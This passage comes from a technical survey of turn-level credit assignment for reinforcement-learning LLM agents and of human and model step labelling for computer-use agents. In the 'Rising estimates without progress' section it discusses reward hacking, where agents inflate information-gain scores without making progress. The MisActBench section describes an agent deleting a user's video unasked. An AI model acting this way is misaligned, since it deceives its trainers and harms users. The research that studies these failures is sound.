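The function $\text{sim}$ scores the word overlap between two state descriptions from 0 to 1, giving rare words more weight. The average includes the turn itself, with a similarity of 1. Suppose it also includes seven other turns whose states are all equally similar to this turn's state. If that similarity is 0.8, the advantage is about half the gap between the turn's return and the average return of the other seven. At 0.5, the advantage is less than 5 percent of the gap, so a turn in a very unusual state still gets little signal.

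Situations that share words are also not always alike. "The fridge is open" and "the fridge is closed" share most of their words but call for different actions. The two WebShop pages above would have a similarity of 1. ProxMO finds comparisons for more turns, but it does not correct false matches.

In Fang and colleagues' experiments, ProxMO beat both earlier methods:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
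|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.3 | 52.2 | 79.8 | 67.2 |
| GiGPO | 85.2 | 62.3 | 89.5 | 74.8 |
| ProxMO | 90.6 | 67.1 | 94.5 | 76.5 |

Training with ProxMO took 1.09 percent longer than with GRPO. ProxMO also changes the run-level advantage, strengthening it for successes on hard tasks and weakening it for failures on easy ones. With the published settings, this adjustment never exceeds 2.3 percent, so most of the gain probably comes from comparing similar states. The size of the gain is uncertain because results for GiGPO vary between teams. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GiGPO scored 85.2 percent on ALFWorld in the ProxMO study, 86.7 in the original GiGPO study and 90.2 in He and colleagues' run with the same length of memory. That spread is about as large as ProxMO's lead over GiGPO.

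### TreeHCA: going back to try something else

Instead of waiting for two runs to meet, a developer can return to a chosen point and have the agent continue differently. Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues (2026), in *TREEHCA*, do this for agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The policy first makes several complete runs. After each turn, the system measures how probable the policy finds the correct answer, given everything so far:

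$$\delta = \ell(\text{history after the turn}) - \ell(\text{history before the turn})$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. A negative $\delta$ suggests that the turn led away from the answer. The system goes back to the history before the worst-scoring turns, has the policy write several alternatives, and carries out each one. It then picks one of them at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\delta}$, and lets the agent finish from there. The original run stays in the data, so training has two outcomes that follow from the same history.

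This procedure favours promising alternatives, so averaging the outcomes would make the earlier turns look too good. To correct for this, TreeHCA weights each branch by $e^{-\delta}$ when it passes results back to the turns before the fork. Suppose the original branch has $e^{\delta} = 0.5$ and fails, for an advantage of −1, while the new one has $e^{\delta} = 2$ and succeeds, for +1. The normalised weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the turn before the fork gets −0.6, where a plain average would give 0. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that such inverse weights fully correct the bias when every branch was chosen by its score. The original branches were not, so in practice the correction is approximate.

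With Qwen2.5-3B and five runs per question, TreeHCA answered 44.9 percent of questions correctly across seven datasets, compared with 43.3 percent for GiGPO. Mukherjee and colleagues also used newer Qwen3 models to compare TreeHCA with AT²PO, which branches where the policy is uncertain. On questions that need several searches, TreeHCA scored 48.5 percent against 47.6 percent for AT²PO with 4 billion parameters, and 50.3 against 48.4 percent with 8 billion. TreeHCA's results had standard deviations of 0.75 and 1.27 points across three training seeds, so the smaller lead is somewhat uncertain. TreeHCA took 9 to 11 percent longer to train than AT²PO.

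Another experiment, on one dataset, separately varied where the method branches and how it weights turns. With TreeHCA's weighting, branching after low-scoring turns gave 51.8 percent, branching at uncertain turns 51.2 percent and branching at random 49.0 percent. Training without branches, using run-level advantages, gave 47.5 percent. With AT²PO's weighting instead, branching after low-scoring turns gave 49.6 percent, less than the 50.8 percent from branching at uncertain turns. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the results suggest that a developer who chooses where to branch also needs to account for that choice when assigning credit.

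TreeHCA needs a known answer for each training question, just as SWEET-RL needs a reference solution. Returning to an earlier point is easy here because searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia changes nothing. For the shop agent, a developer would also have to restore the database.

### What matching and restoring can establish

Zhang's survey contains two results about when such comparisons measure what a turn contributed. The first uses the strict definition of credit introduced earlier, which for a turn $u$ is

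$$\Delta_u = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau^{u \leftarrow a}) - R(\tau^{u \leftarrow a'}) \mid z_u,\ \rho\big]$$

where $a$ is the action taken, $a'$ is an alternative drawn from a stated distribution, and $\tau^{u \leftarrow a}$ is the run that follows when the agent takes action $a$ at that turn. $z_u$ is the full state just before the turn, including the parts the agent cannot see, and $\rho$ covers everything that must stay the same afterwards . If a researcher restores $z_u$, tries both actions and keeps $\rho$ fixed, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta_u$. Giving both branches the same random numbers can make the estimate more precise without changing what it measures.

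The second result is that logged text alone may not reveal even whether an action helps or harms. The payment service with two hidden modes was an example, and the table sets out the two worlds that fit its logs:

| Hidden mode | Tool used | Logged reward | Other tool's reward if the first tool works in both modes | Other tool's reward if the second tool works in both modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
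| Suits the first tool | First | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suits the second tool | Second | 1 | 1 | 0 |

GiGPO would put all these refund calls in one group. Every return in that group is 1, so both tools would receive an additional advantage of zero.

In this example, something outside the recorded text must guide the choice of action. That can happen in WebShop if the program matches states by page alone. The selected colour and size are then the hidden mode, because the agent remembers selecting them and clicks "Buy Now" only afterwards. Zhang gives two conditions under which logs are enough without restoring anything. Among turns with the same matched state, the choice of action must be unrelated to anything else that affects the reward, and each action must have some chance of occurring. Matching on the agent's whole prompt would satisfy the first condition if the policy's choice depends only on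 that prompt and chance. HGPO's deepest groups come close to this, although they match past states and not past actions. GiGPO's groups and ProxMO's similar states are further from it. Zhang therefore accepts GiGPO's gains over GRPO but does not treat them as proof that its advantages measure what each turn caused.

Restoring a state can be inexact and slow. Feeding the same text back to a model may not reproduce even the model's internal state exactly. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to see how much their results differ by chance. Resetting an agent's environment can take seconds to minutes.

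The comparison may also need many repetitions, because an unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. If one action leads to success 50 percent of the time and another 60 percent, it takes about 200 continuations of each for the difference to reach two standard errors. Testing one alternative this precisely at every turn of a 64-turn software repair would take more than 25,000 continuations.

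## Scoring a turn by the change in expected success: TRACE

Restoring a state and trying other actions shows what a turn contributed, but it takes many extra runs. A developer who can estimate the agent's chance of success at every point in a run can use less computation by scoring each turn as the estimate after it minus the estimate before it.

Suppose a search agent starts with a 30 percent chance of answering a question correctly. Its first search returns nothing useful. It then opens a page that names the right person, reads a misleading article, and gives the correct answer anyway.

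| Turn | Estimate before | Estimate after | Change | Final reward minus estimate before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless search | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | +0.70 |
| Opens the right page | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.40 | +0.70 |
| Reads a misleading article | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 | +0.30 |
| Gives the correct answer | 0.50 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.50 |

The changes add up to 0.70, the final reward minus the starting estimate, because every estimate in between is added once and subtracted once. The agent therefore gains nothing by lowering its expected success and then restoring it. The last column shows the advantage that *T1* used for terminal tasks. It equals the turn's own change plus all later changes, so even the useless search gets +0.70.

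Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) is a compromise between the two columns:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the change at turn $t$ (a temporal difference, in RL terms), $\gamma$ is the discount, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight later changes get. Without discounting, $\lambda = 0$ gives the "Change" column and $\lambda = 1$ gives the last column. If the estimates are the policy's true values, the average of $\delta_t$ over everything the tool might return equals the advantage of the action. In a single run, $\delta_t$ also depends on which result the tool happened to return.

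### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when a developer can add rewards for progress without changing which policy is best. The added reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ must have the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$, the potential, can be any function of the state. In the example, $\gamma$ is 1 and the potential is the estimate before each turn, with 0 once the run has ended. The last turn then earns −0.50 from the potential and 1 for the correct answer, which gives the +0.50 in the table. Every successful run totals 0.70 and every failed run −0.30, whatever route it took. All policies lose the same 0.30, so their ranking stays the same.

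This holds even if the potential is a poor estimate. From any turn onward, the added rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_t)$, which does not depend on the agent's next action. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal. In one early experiment, an agent rewarded for riding a bicycle toward a goal rode in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly.

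Common adjustments can break the guarantee. If a developer clips negative changes to zero, an agent earns 0.20 each time its estimated chance of success falls from 0.70 to 0.50 and recovers. Normalisation usually subtracts the group's average change from every turn, which makes the total depend on the number of turns. If the average is 0.10, a run of eight turns loses 0.80 and a run of four loses 0.40, even if both start and end at the same estimates. Dividing all the added rewards by one fixed number preserves the guarantee, because it only rescales the potential.

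The guarantee also requires training to credit each turn with all the rewards that follow it. If a turn receives only its own change, training reinforces any action that raises a mistaken estimate, even if the action doesn't help complete the task. *TIPS* (Xie et al.) keeps the potential-based form and uses a teacher model's probability of the correct answer as the potential. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its average share of exactly correct answers was 11.8 percent higher than PPO's. TRACE uses a similar estimate but lacks the guarantee.

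### How TRACE scores a tool call

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train agents that may search dozens of times before answering. They cut each run after every tool result. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the question and the first $k$ tool calls with their results, and TRACE records $\bar{\ell}_k$, the average log-probability that this model gives to the tokens of the known correct answer. The credit for the next tool call is

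$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}, \qquad d_k = -\bar{\ell}_k + 0.1$$

The quantity $d_k$ measures how far the answer still is from being certain, and the 0.1 prevents division by a number near zero. A call that halves this gap earns $\log 2$, about 0.69, whatever the gap's size. Two calls each raised the log-probability by about 3.55, but the one that raised it from −5.1 to −1.6 earned 1.18, and the one that raised it from −10.7 to −7.1 earned 0.41.

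These values measure how predictable the answer has become to the frozen model, not the chance of success, and the agent may still answer wrongly.

In one run, the agent had to find where a boxing match took place. Its search scored 0.88, opening a match report that named the venue scored 5.86, and searching the text of the same page scored 0.00. The search deserves some credit for leading to the report, so TRACE takes a weighted average of each score and the next two, using weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. This raises the search's score to 2.28.

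TRACE then brings in the checked outcome. For the last three tool calls, it adds a multiple of the run's GRPO advantage $A^{\text{run}}$ to the turn credit, with a factor of 1.6 for the final call and less for the two before it. With $r_k$ as the resulting turn credit, every token of the turn gets

$$\hat{A}_k = A^{\text{run}} + 0.2\, r_k$$

The redundant text search in the boxing run therefore still gains from being the last call before a correct answer.

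Averaging can turn a call's positive score negative, as it did in one failed run. The agent had to find how many of three women in a television programme shared a surname, and after six calls the evidence supported the correct answer, two. The agent then searched an incomplete page for "Bush", found no match, and answered zero. That last call scored −4.05. The call before it scored +0.98, but averaging changes this to −1.26, before the outcome is added.

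The first search in this run has an averaged credit of 0.63. If two of the eight attempts at the question had succeeded, the GRPO advantage of a failed run would be −0.58, and TRACE would give the first search −0.45. Training would still make a useful search less likely, though by less than under GRPO. If all eight had failed, GRPO would give no signal, while TRACE would give this search +0.13.

The 1999 guarantee does not apply to TRACE, because TRACE keeps the value reached at the end of the run and looks only three changes ahead. Tao and colleagues describe the averaging and the outcome term as a deliberate trade-off to give credit to earlier calls that helped lead to a later discovery.

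### Tasks, results and cost

An LLM wrote training questions that required at least two documents, so that one search could not answer them. A separate LLM call then had to reach the same answer from the documents alone. The agent had up to 60 tool turns to search, open documents and find text in them. Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on this fixed collection without supervised fine-tuning first.

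They tested the models on BrowseComp-Plus, which also has a fixed collection, and on three benchmarks that use the live web. The baselines used the same data, tools and outcome reward. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that weights updates by the probability of the whole sequence instead of the probability of each token.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, 4B | Average of four benchmarks, 4B | BrowseComp-Plus, 30B | Average of four benchmarks, 30B |
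|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.2 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 32.5 |
| GSPO | 29.7 | 28.2 | 39.7 | 33.3 |
| GiGPO | 27.7 | 26.5 | 33.0 | 29.7 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 34.0 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained models comes from reinforcement learning with the outcome reward, and TRACE adds about five or six points to GRPO. BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions, so TRACE's lead over GRPO is more than two standard errors for both models. Its 2.9-point lead over GSPO with the larger model is about one standard error. These standard errors include sampling error in the questions but not variation between training runs. Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent of the same size with a different training pipeline, averaged 58.4 on the four benchmarks.

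The ablations used the smaller model on BrowseComp-Plus, with one training run each. Adding raw changes in log-probability to GRPO raised the score from 30.0 to 32.4, and using the log-ratio instead raised it to 35.5. The longest look-ahead scored 28.9, below GRPO alone, presumably because turns received credit for later discoveries that had little to do with them. Increasing the weight on turn credit raised the score from 33.6 to 35.6, but further increases lowered it to 31.1. Scoring turns with a checkpoint from 200 steps into training gave 36.1, about the same as scoring with the starting model, so the method does not seem to need a particularly strong scorer.

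TRACE adds only one batched forward pass through the frozen model, with no critic to train and no continuations to run. However, it needs a short, known answer. Tao and colleagues doubt that the probability of one reference output would measure progress as well when the output is a code change across several files, since many changes might be correct.

### Other ways to estimate the value

Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method for mathematical reasoning, estimates a step's value by having the policy finish the solution several times from that point. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a step is worth 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. With 16 continuations, a step with a 30 percent chance of success and one with a 70 percent chance would each get a 1 more than 99 percent of the time. The most useful turn in the opening example would therefore usually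 get no credit. Using the fraction of successes avoids this, but with 16 continuations at each point, the estimate of a true fall from 0.70 to 0.50 has a standard error of 0.17. The method also requires restoring an agent's environment before every continuation.

AgentPRM avoids extra continuations by learning from whole runs. A model predicts the chance of success after each action, and its training targets combine the final outcome with its own later predictions through GAE. It also learns to predict how that chance changes from one action to the next. On 100 WebShop tasks, Xi and colleagues had a policy try several actions at each turn and keep those the model scored highest. The policy solved 76.0 percent of the tasks with AgentPRM and 70.5 percent with a model trained on repeated continuations, which had required 1.9 times as many tokens. But the second model used the any-success labels,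 so the comparison may understate how well repeated continuations can work.

Like DPO over several turns, AgentPRM's formula for the change in value assumes that the environment is deterministic. The shop's refund tool works 80 percent of the time, so the value just after the agent issues the call is 0.8. If the tool times out, the value after the agent's apology is 0, so the apology gets −0.8 for a failure that came before it. TRACE measures the value after each tool result, so it assigns the drop to the refund call instead.

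*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduces IGPO, which rewards each turn with the raw change in the policy's log-probability of the correct answer. TreeHCA uses the same measure to choose where to branch. TRACE's scorer is frozen, but IGPO scores turns with the policy itself, which changes during training. IGPO normalises the changes across the group, then gives each turn the sum of its own normalised change and those of all later turns. Because normalising subtracts the mean, this sum depends on the number of turns left, as in the example with eight turns and four. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, IGPO's average score for word overlap with the correct answers was 60.2, compared with 51.9 for GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, which more often fails every attempt in a group, the scores were 48.9 and 32.3. The additional scoring took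 less than 0.02 percent of training time, but IGPO, like TRACE, requires a known answer.

A critic needs only the outcome reward. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, a method from October 2026, train one critic with two output layers. One estimates the value before each turn and the other the value before each token. Both produce advantages through GAE, and the token at position $j$ of turn $k$ gets

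$$\hat{A}_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\big(A^{\text{token}}_{k,j} - \text{mean}_j\, A^{\text{token}}_{k,j}\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the token part. Suppose the turn's advantage is 0.4, its three tokens have advantages of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, and $\alpha$ is 1. The tokens then get 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Their average is still 0.4, so the token estimates can move credit within a turn but cannot change how much the turn gets.

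With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, VETTA solved 73.8 percent of WebShop tasks, while GiGPO solved 67.4 percent. In a separate comparison, adding the token advantages without subtracting their mean lowered success from 72.8 to 55.0 percent. Chen and colleagues repeated the tests but not the training, so the size of that effect is uncertain. They also kept only the first two of the critic's 28 layers, which cut its median time per WebShop training step from 92.2 to 7.9 seconds and gave better results than the full critic. But a critic has little to learn from when nearly every run fails, which was one of Tao and colleagues' reasons for using a frozen model.

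### Rising estimates without progress

All these methods can give a turn undeserved credit or blame, and one cause is luck. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) describes a search that scored −0.915 because the search engine returned a song instead of the magazine the agent was looking for. If the estimates are accurate, such luck averages out over many runs, and a turn's own change in expected success leaves out the luck of later turns. Training on final rewards includes the luck of both the turn itself and later turns.

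Errors in the estimator do not average out. The −4.05 for the "Bush" search may be partly the frozen model's mistake, since the page was incomplete and the missing match proved nothing. In *CIGPO* (2026), which also rewards information gain, runs with correct answers averaged a total gain of 4.06, while runs with wrong answers in a valid format averaged 2.10. Some of the runs with wrong answers may have found good evidence and then misread it, and so deserved the credit. Others may have gained from text that made the answer more likely without supporting it. *IG-Search* (2026) tries to remove part of this error by comparing the documents a search returned with random ones. This controls for the effect of adding any document, but not for a lucky search result, and it makes each training step about 6.4 percent longer.

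The more serious worry is that the policy will learn to produce such errors, which was one of DeepSeek's reasons for rewarding only the final result. An agent trained with TRACE could write many possible answers into its search queries. Those queries are part of the frozen model's input, so they may raise the probability it assigns to the correct answer. Kong and colleagues similarly warn that an agent trained with InfoPO could earn credit with broad questions such as "Could you tell me more?" that bring long replies but none of the missing details. Value differences prevent the agent from collecting the same gain repeatedly, but it could still reach a high estimate without making progress on the task.

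Xi and colleagues found that selecting for a high estimate can lower success. Using a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on WebShop, they widened the search from two candidates at a time to eight. When a model trained only to predict the outcome of whole runs guided the search, success fell from 19.5 to 8.0 percent. With AgentPRM as the guide, it rose from 30.5 to 62.5 percent, so a better estimator can tolerate stronger selection. The policy was fixed in these experiments, but a policy in training could also learn new ways to get high estimates without succeeding.

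Developers' main protection is to keep the checked outcome in the reward. TRACE's score fell when turn credit had too much weight, which fits this advice. IGPO provides some evidence that the danger is limited when the correct answer is known. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5 when trained on information gain alone, slightly above GRPO's 51.9. Its answers should have become worse if the policy had mainly learned to raise the estimate by tricks. Combining information gain with the checked outcome still did much better, at 60.2.

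Wang and colleagues also tested whether IGPO's correct answers rested on sound reasoning. They took questions that both the IGPO and GRPO agents had answered correctly, removed the final answers, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to infer them from the remaining reasoning. It succeeded for 92.0 percent of the IGPO runs and 89.0 percent of the GRPO runs. This is evidence against hidden shortcuts in successful runs, but the sample excludes runs in which the policy raised the estimate and then answered wrongly.

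Tao and colleagues checked their estimates against outcomes. Over 830 runs, the total log-ratio credit correlated with success at 0.71, compared with 0.60 for raw changes in log-probability. A total can predict success well even when the method divides it wrongly among the turns. A developer could test the division by taking a sample of turns, restoring the states before and after each one, and running continuations from those states.

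## Human labels for every step: OSWorld-Pro

Automatic turn scores such as TRACE's need to be checked, and one option is to compare them with labels from people who read a run and judge every step (turn). In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA collected such labels for agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. People labeled one run on each of 305 tasks. The runs averaged 55 steps, with four labels per step, for a total of 67,264 labels.

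### Four questions about each step

The tasks are long. One requires a spreadsheet of revenue and expenses with a chart, a written report that refers to the spreadsheet, and a presentation that includes the chart. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model, split each task into an average of 9.2 subgoals, and people corrected the lists. The team kept only tasks whose subgoals must be completed in order.

For every step, an annotator decides which subgoal the agent is working on, whether the environment allows the agent to complete it, whether the step makes visible progress on it, and whether the step completes it. In an example from the guidelines, the agent has to open a presentation, add a slide at the end, change the slide's title and save the file under a new name. A click on "New Slide" targets the second subgoal. If the program allows new slides and one appears at the end, the click advances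 and completes that subgoal.

If a subgoal is infeasible, for instance because a required file is missing, no step towards it can count as progress. A step's target must be the previous step's subgoal or the next one on the list. Checking finished work usually doesn't count as progress, unless it reveals a problem that changes what the agent does next.

The labels therefore depend heavily on the list of subgoals. Suppose the list for the broken kettle were "find the order, pay the refund, tell the customer". Every step of run A would advance or complete a subgoal, and the labels would not show that the agent had skipped the identity check.

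The work involved 25 annotators and reviewers in five countries, more than half of them in India. Annotators needed a bachelor's degree and at least six months' experience labelling computer-use runs, and they had to pass tests in English, Linux and the labelling procedure. They were not allowed to use language models. Reviewers at first only commented on the annotators' labels, but they struggled to give thorough feedback on such long runs. Wang and colleagues therefore had each reviewer label the whole run before seeing the annotator's labels. The labelling software then highlighted the differences, and the reviewer returned the task for rework if the two sets of labels differed on more than 5 percent of steps.

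### What final success does not show

A check of the final state gives a score of zero both to an agent that fails at the first subgoal and to one that fails at the ninth. In the labelled runs, agents completed 65 percent of the subgoals and never attempted 23 percent. Only 60 percent of steps made progress. Agents spent an average of 18.8 steps on subgoals that turned out to be infeasible, compared with 6.2 on those they completed.

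Wang and colleagues then ran newer models on the same tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in place of the human annotators:

| Model | Tasks with every feasible subgoal completed | Clicks that made progress | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps per infeasible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 88.0% | 9.9 | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 89.0% | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 86.9% | 4.9 | 17.8 |
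| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 39.0% | 21.2 | 80.7 |

The first three models have similar success rates, since a difference of one or two points on 305 tasks is within sampling error. But Sonnet 5 took twice as many steps per completed subgoal as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it kept trying impossible subgoals four times as long as Opus 5. MiniMax M3 often missed the button it was trying to click, which a developer could address with training on pointer control. Averages can hide long unproductive stretches. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but got stuck several times, once for 59 steps of irrelevant actions.

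### Other questions about the same behaviour

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ask annotators to give each whole run two labels. The outcome label records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process label records how well the agent carried out each part, without counting obstacles outside its control against it. Run B, in which the refund tool timed out, would fail on outcome and could do well on process, although the guidelines penalise giving up after a single failed attempt. The dataset, CUAVerifierBench, has 246 web-browsing runs with both labels.

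The process label comes from a list of criteria, each worth some points. Annotators score each criterion separately so that the agent loses points only once for each mistake. In one run, the agent had to find the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest surname. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not for the later step, in which it correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth.

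*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers the narrower question of whether an action belongs in the task at all. Its dataset, MisActBench, contains 2,264 actions from 558 runs, labelled by three annotators. An action is aligned if it serves the user's request, causes no unauthorised harm, and could plausibly help to complete the task. It doesn't have to succeed, so a click that misses its button is aligned, although *OSWorld-Pro* would record no progress. In another example, the user asks the agent to extract the subtitles from a video, and the agent does so and then deletes the video to tidy up. MisActBench classes the deletion as harmful unintended behaviour, whereas the four questions in *OSWorld-Pro* would treat it as a step with no target, the same as opening an irrelevant menu.

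In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, October 2026), ten graduate researchers read 619 failed runs and marked the root cause, which is the earliest mistake that the agent never undid and that turned a solvable task into a failure. They also marked the later step, if there was one, at which the agent noticed the mistake. In one run, the agent skipped seven real payment records at step 14 and invented charges instead. The false figures ended up in a saved memo and, 50 steps later, in a draft post.

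About four-fifths of the root causes were errors of perception, planning or stopping, such as misreading a record or declaring the task finished too early. These errors showed no visible sign for a median of 17 steps, and 60 percent became visible only at the final step. An annotator who judges each step from its own screen would miss many of them. Knowing where the mistake occurred also helps an agent recover. Hu and colleagues restarted agents from 2,250 points after a mistake, and the agents recovered in 102 cases without help, in 145 when told that an error existed, and in 226 when told where it was. About 90 percent of attempts failed even when the agents were told the location, so finding the mistake was only part of the difficulty.

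People can also check a model's criticism instead of writing their own. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three open-weight judge configurations flagged steps as wrong in customer-service and data-analysis runs. Three data scientists then marked each flag as correct, correct about the step but not the reason, or a false alarm.

### How the question affects agreement

Most of these studies measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, as for Plan-RewardBench, and the others use a close relative. The formula for kappa is

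$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label.

| Study | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Which subgoal does the step target? | 0.99 |
| | Does the step complete it? | 0.94 |
| | Does the step advance it? | 0.87 |
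| | Is the subgoal feasible? | 0.85 |
| Ning and colleagues | Is the action aligned, and if not, what kind of deviation is it? | 0.84 (Fleiss' kappa) |
| Hu and colleagues | Where and how did the run go wrong? | 0.77–0.88 |
| Pisupati and colleagues | Is the model's criticism right? | 0.78 (Krippendorff's alpha) |
| Rosset and colleagues | Would a user consider the task done? | 0.57 |
| | Did the agent carry it out well? | 0.45 |

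Agreement values from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the runs, the annotators' training and how common each label is. Comparisons within a study are more informative. Rosset and colleagues had the same people judge both the process and the outcome of the same runs, and the annotators agreed less on process. Agreement fell further, to 0.36, when they scored the process criterion by criterion and a total of at least 80 percent counted as good. Many pairs of scores were close but fell on opposite sides of that threshold.

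The high agreement on targets in *OSWorld-Pro* is partly due to the rule that a step can target only the current subgoal or the next one. Completion is also fairly easy to see on the screen. Feasibility is harder to judge because a menu option that seems to be missing may be inside a submenu that nobody has opened. Judgments of progress can depend on what the annotator considers important. If the agent adds a function to a program but introduces a bug, both "yes" and "no" are defensible.

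The 0.84 for MisActBench partly reflects how Ning and colleagues prepared the data. One annotator had already removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on an empty area. The researchers instructed annotators to choose "aligned" whenever an action could plausibly help. Many of the misaligned actions came from runs in which an attack had succeeded or from harmful detours the researchers had deliberately inserted, both of which are easier to recognise than subtle lapses. Most of the remaining disagreements were about how serious a harm was. Developers can use the same techniques to make labels more consistent, but the labels will contain less information about borderline steps.

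### The cost of reading a run

Counsel's annotators needed about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and 30 minutes for a data-analysis run. They only had to check the flagged steps, not search the others for errors. Pisupati and colleagues cite about two hours for annotating a software-repair run from SWE-bench.

Labelling every step took much longer. An *OSWorld-Pro* annotator spent 5 to 20 hours on one run, and the whole dataset took more than 5,000 person-hours, or about 18 minutes per step, including the reviewers' work. At this rate, labelling one GRPO group of 16 runs of the same length would take more than 250 hours, and the policy would have changed long before the labels were ready. Human step labels are therefore more practical for testing an automatic judge, or perhaps for training one, than for rewarding a policy directly.

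Checking judges' flags takes less work than labeling every step. With this method, Counsel can measure how often a judge raises a false alarm, but not how many errors all the judges missed.

### Seeing a model's verdict first

Checking a model's work may also influence the person checking it. Rosset and colleagues measured this influence with the Universal Verifier, their automatic judge of web-browsing runs. The verifier writes its scoring criteria from the task alone, so it cannot tailor them to what the agent did. It then rates every screenshot's relevance to each criterion, examines the most relevant ones, compares them with the agent's claims, and gives separate verdicts on process and outcome.

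Annotators hired through the company Browserbase judged 106 runs, with two people on nearly every run. They first worked without the verifier's results, then saw its verdicts and reasoning and said whether they agreed. After seeing them, the annotators changed 34 outcome judgments (16.6 percent), 33 of them towards the verifier's verdict. In 31 cases, they changed a success to a failure. They also changed 25 process judgments, 24 of them towards the verifier's.

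Some of these changes were corrections. One annotator had approved a search for the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions, because the agent had set all the filters correctly. The verifier flagged a cheaper car in the results. In other cases, annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation. Rosset and colleagues did not show annotators any deliberately false verdicts, so the experiment cannot distinguish correction from deference.

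The change made the verifier look much better, raising its agreement with the annotators' outcome labels from 0.39 to 0.63. The annotators agreed with each other on 82.5 percent of runs, up from 79.6 percent, but their kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. This is because two people would agree more often by chance when more runs are labelled as failures. The formula above implies that this chance agreement, $p_e$, rose from about 0.53 to 0.63.

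Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. For outcomes on the Browserbase runs, they base this on a kappa of 0.58, calculated from labels that the annotators gave after seeing the verdict. The labels they gave before seeing it do not support the claim, since kappa is 0.39 for the verifier and 0.57 between people. The claim is better supported for process, where the verifier's 0.43 is close to the agreement between people even with the earlier labels.

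Counsel's annotators saw the model's criticism before judging, and they rejected 287 of its 1,131 flags as false alarms. People therefore don't simply accept what a model tells them, but nobody knows how many flags these annotators would have raised themselves. *OSWorld-Pro*'s reviewers avoid this problem by labelling blind, which requires each run to be labelled twice.

### Models as judges of steps

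A model that could replace the annotators would remove most of the cost. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled all the *OSWorld-Pro* runs for about $250. The table compares the model with human annotators, using F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the "yes" and "no" answers.

| Question | People | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does the step target? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Does the step complete it? | 97.6 | 94.3 |
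| Does the step advance it? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |

The model was nearly as good as people at recognising completed subgoals, so a developer could plausibly use it to reward an agent for completing them. It was much weaker at judging progress, so the click figures in the earlier table are less certain than the completion rates. It was also too optimistic about feasibility, marking 5.1 percent of cases as infeasible at its highest reasoning setting and 9.7 percent with no reasoning, while people marked 15.3 percent. An agent rewarded by this judge could learn to keep trying impossible subgoals.

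The Universal Verifier's errors have a different pattern. On the 140 runs that Rosset and colleagues labelled in-house, it accepted only 1 percent of the runs people had marked as failures, compared with 22 and 45 percent for two earlier judges. But it rejected 32 percent of those they had marked as successes. As a filter for training data, it would let in few failed runs but discard many successful ones.

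On MisActBench, the best automatic detector found 77 percent of the misaligned actions, and 90 percent of its warnings were right. Its task was harder than the annotators' because it had to decide before the action took place, while they could see the next screenshot. In Counsel, GPT-OSS-120B was a more reliable judge when it reasoned more. Its share of false alarms fell from 41 percent at the low reasoning setting to 16 percent at the high one.

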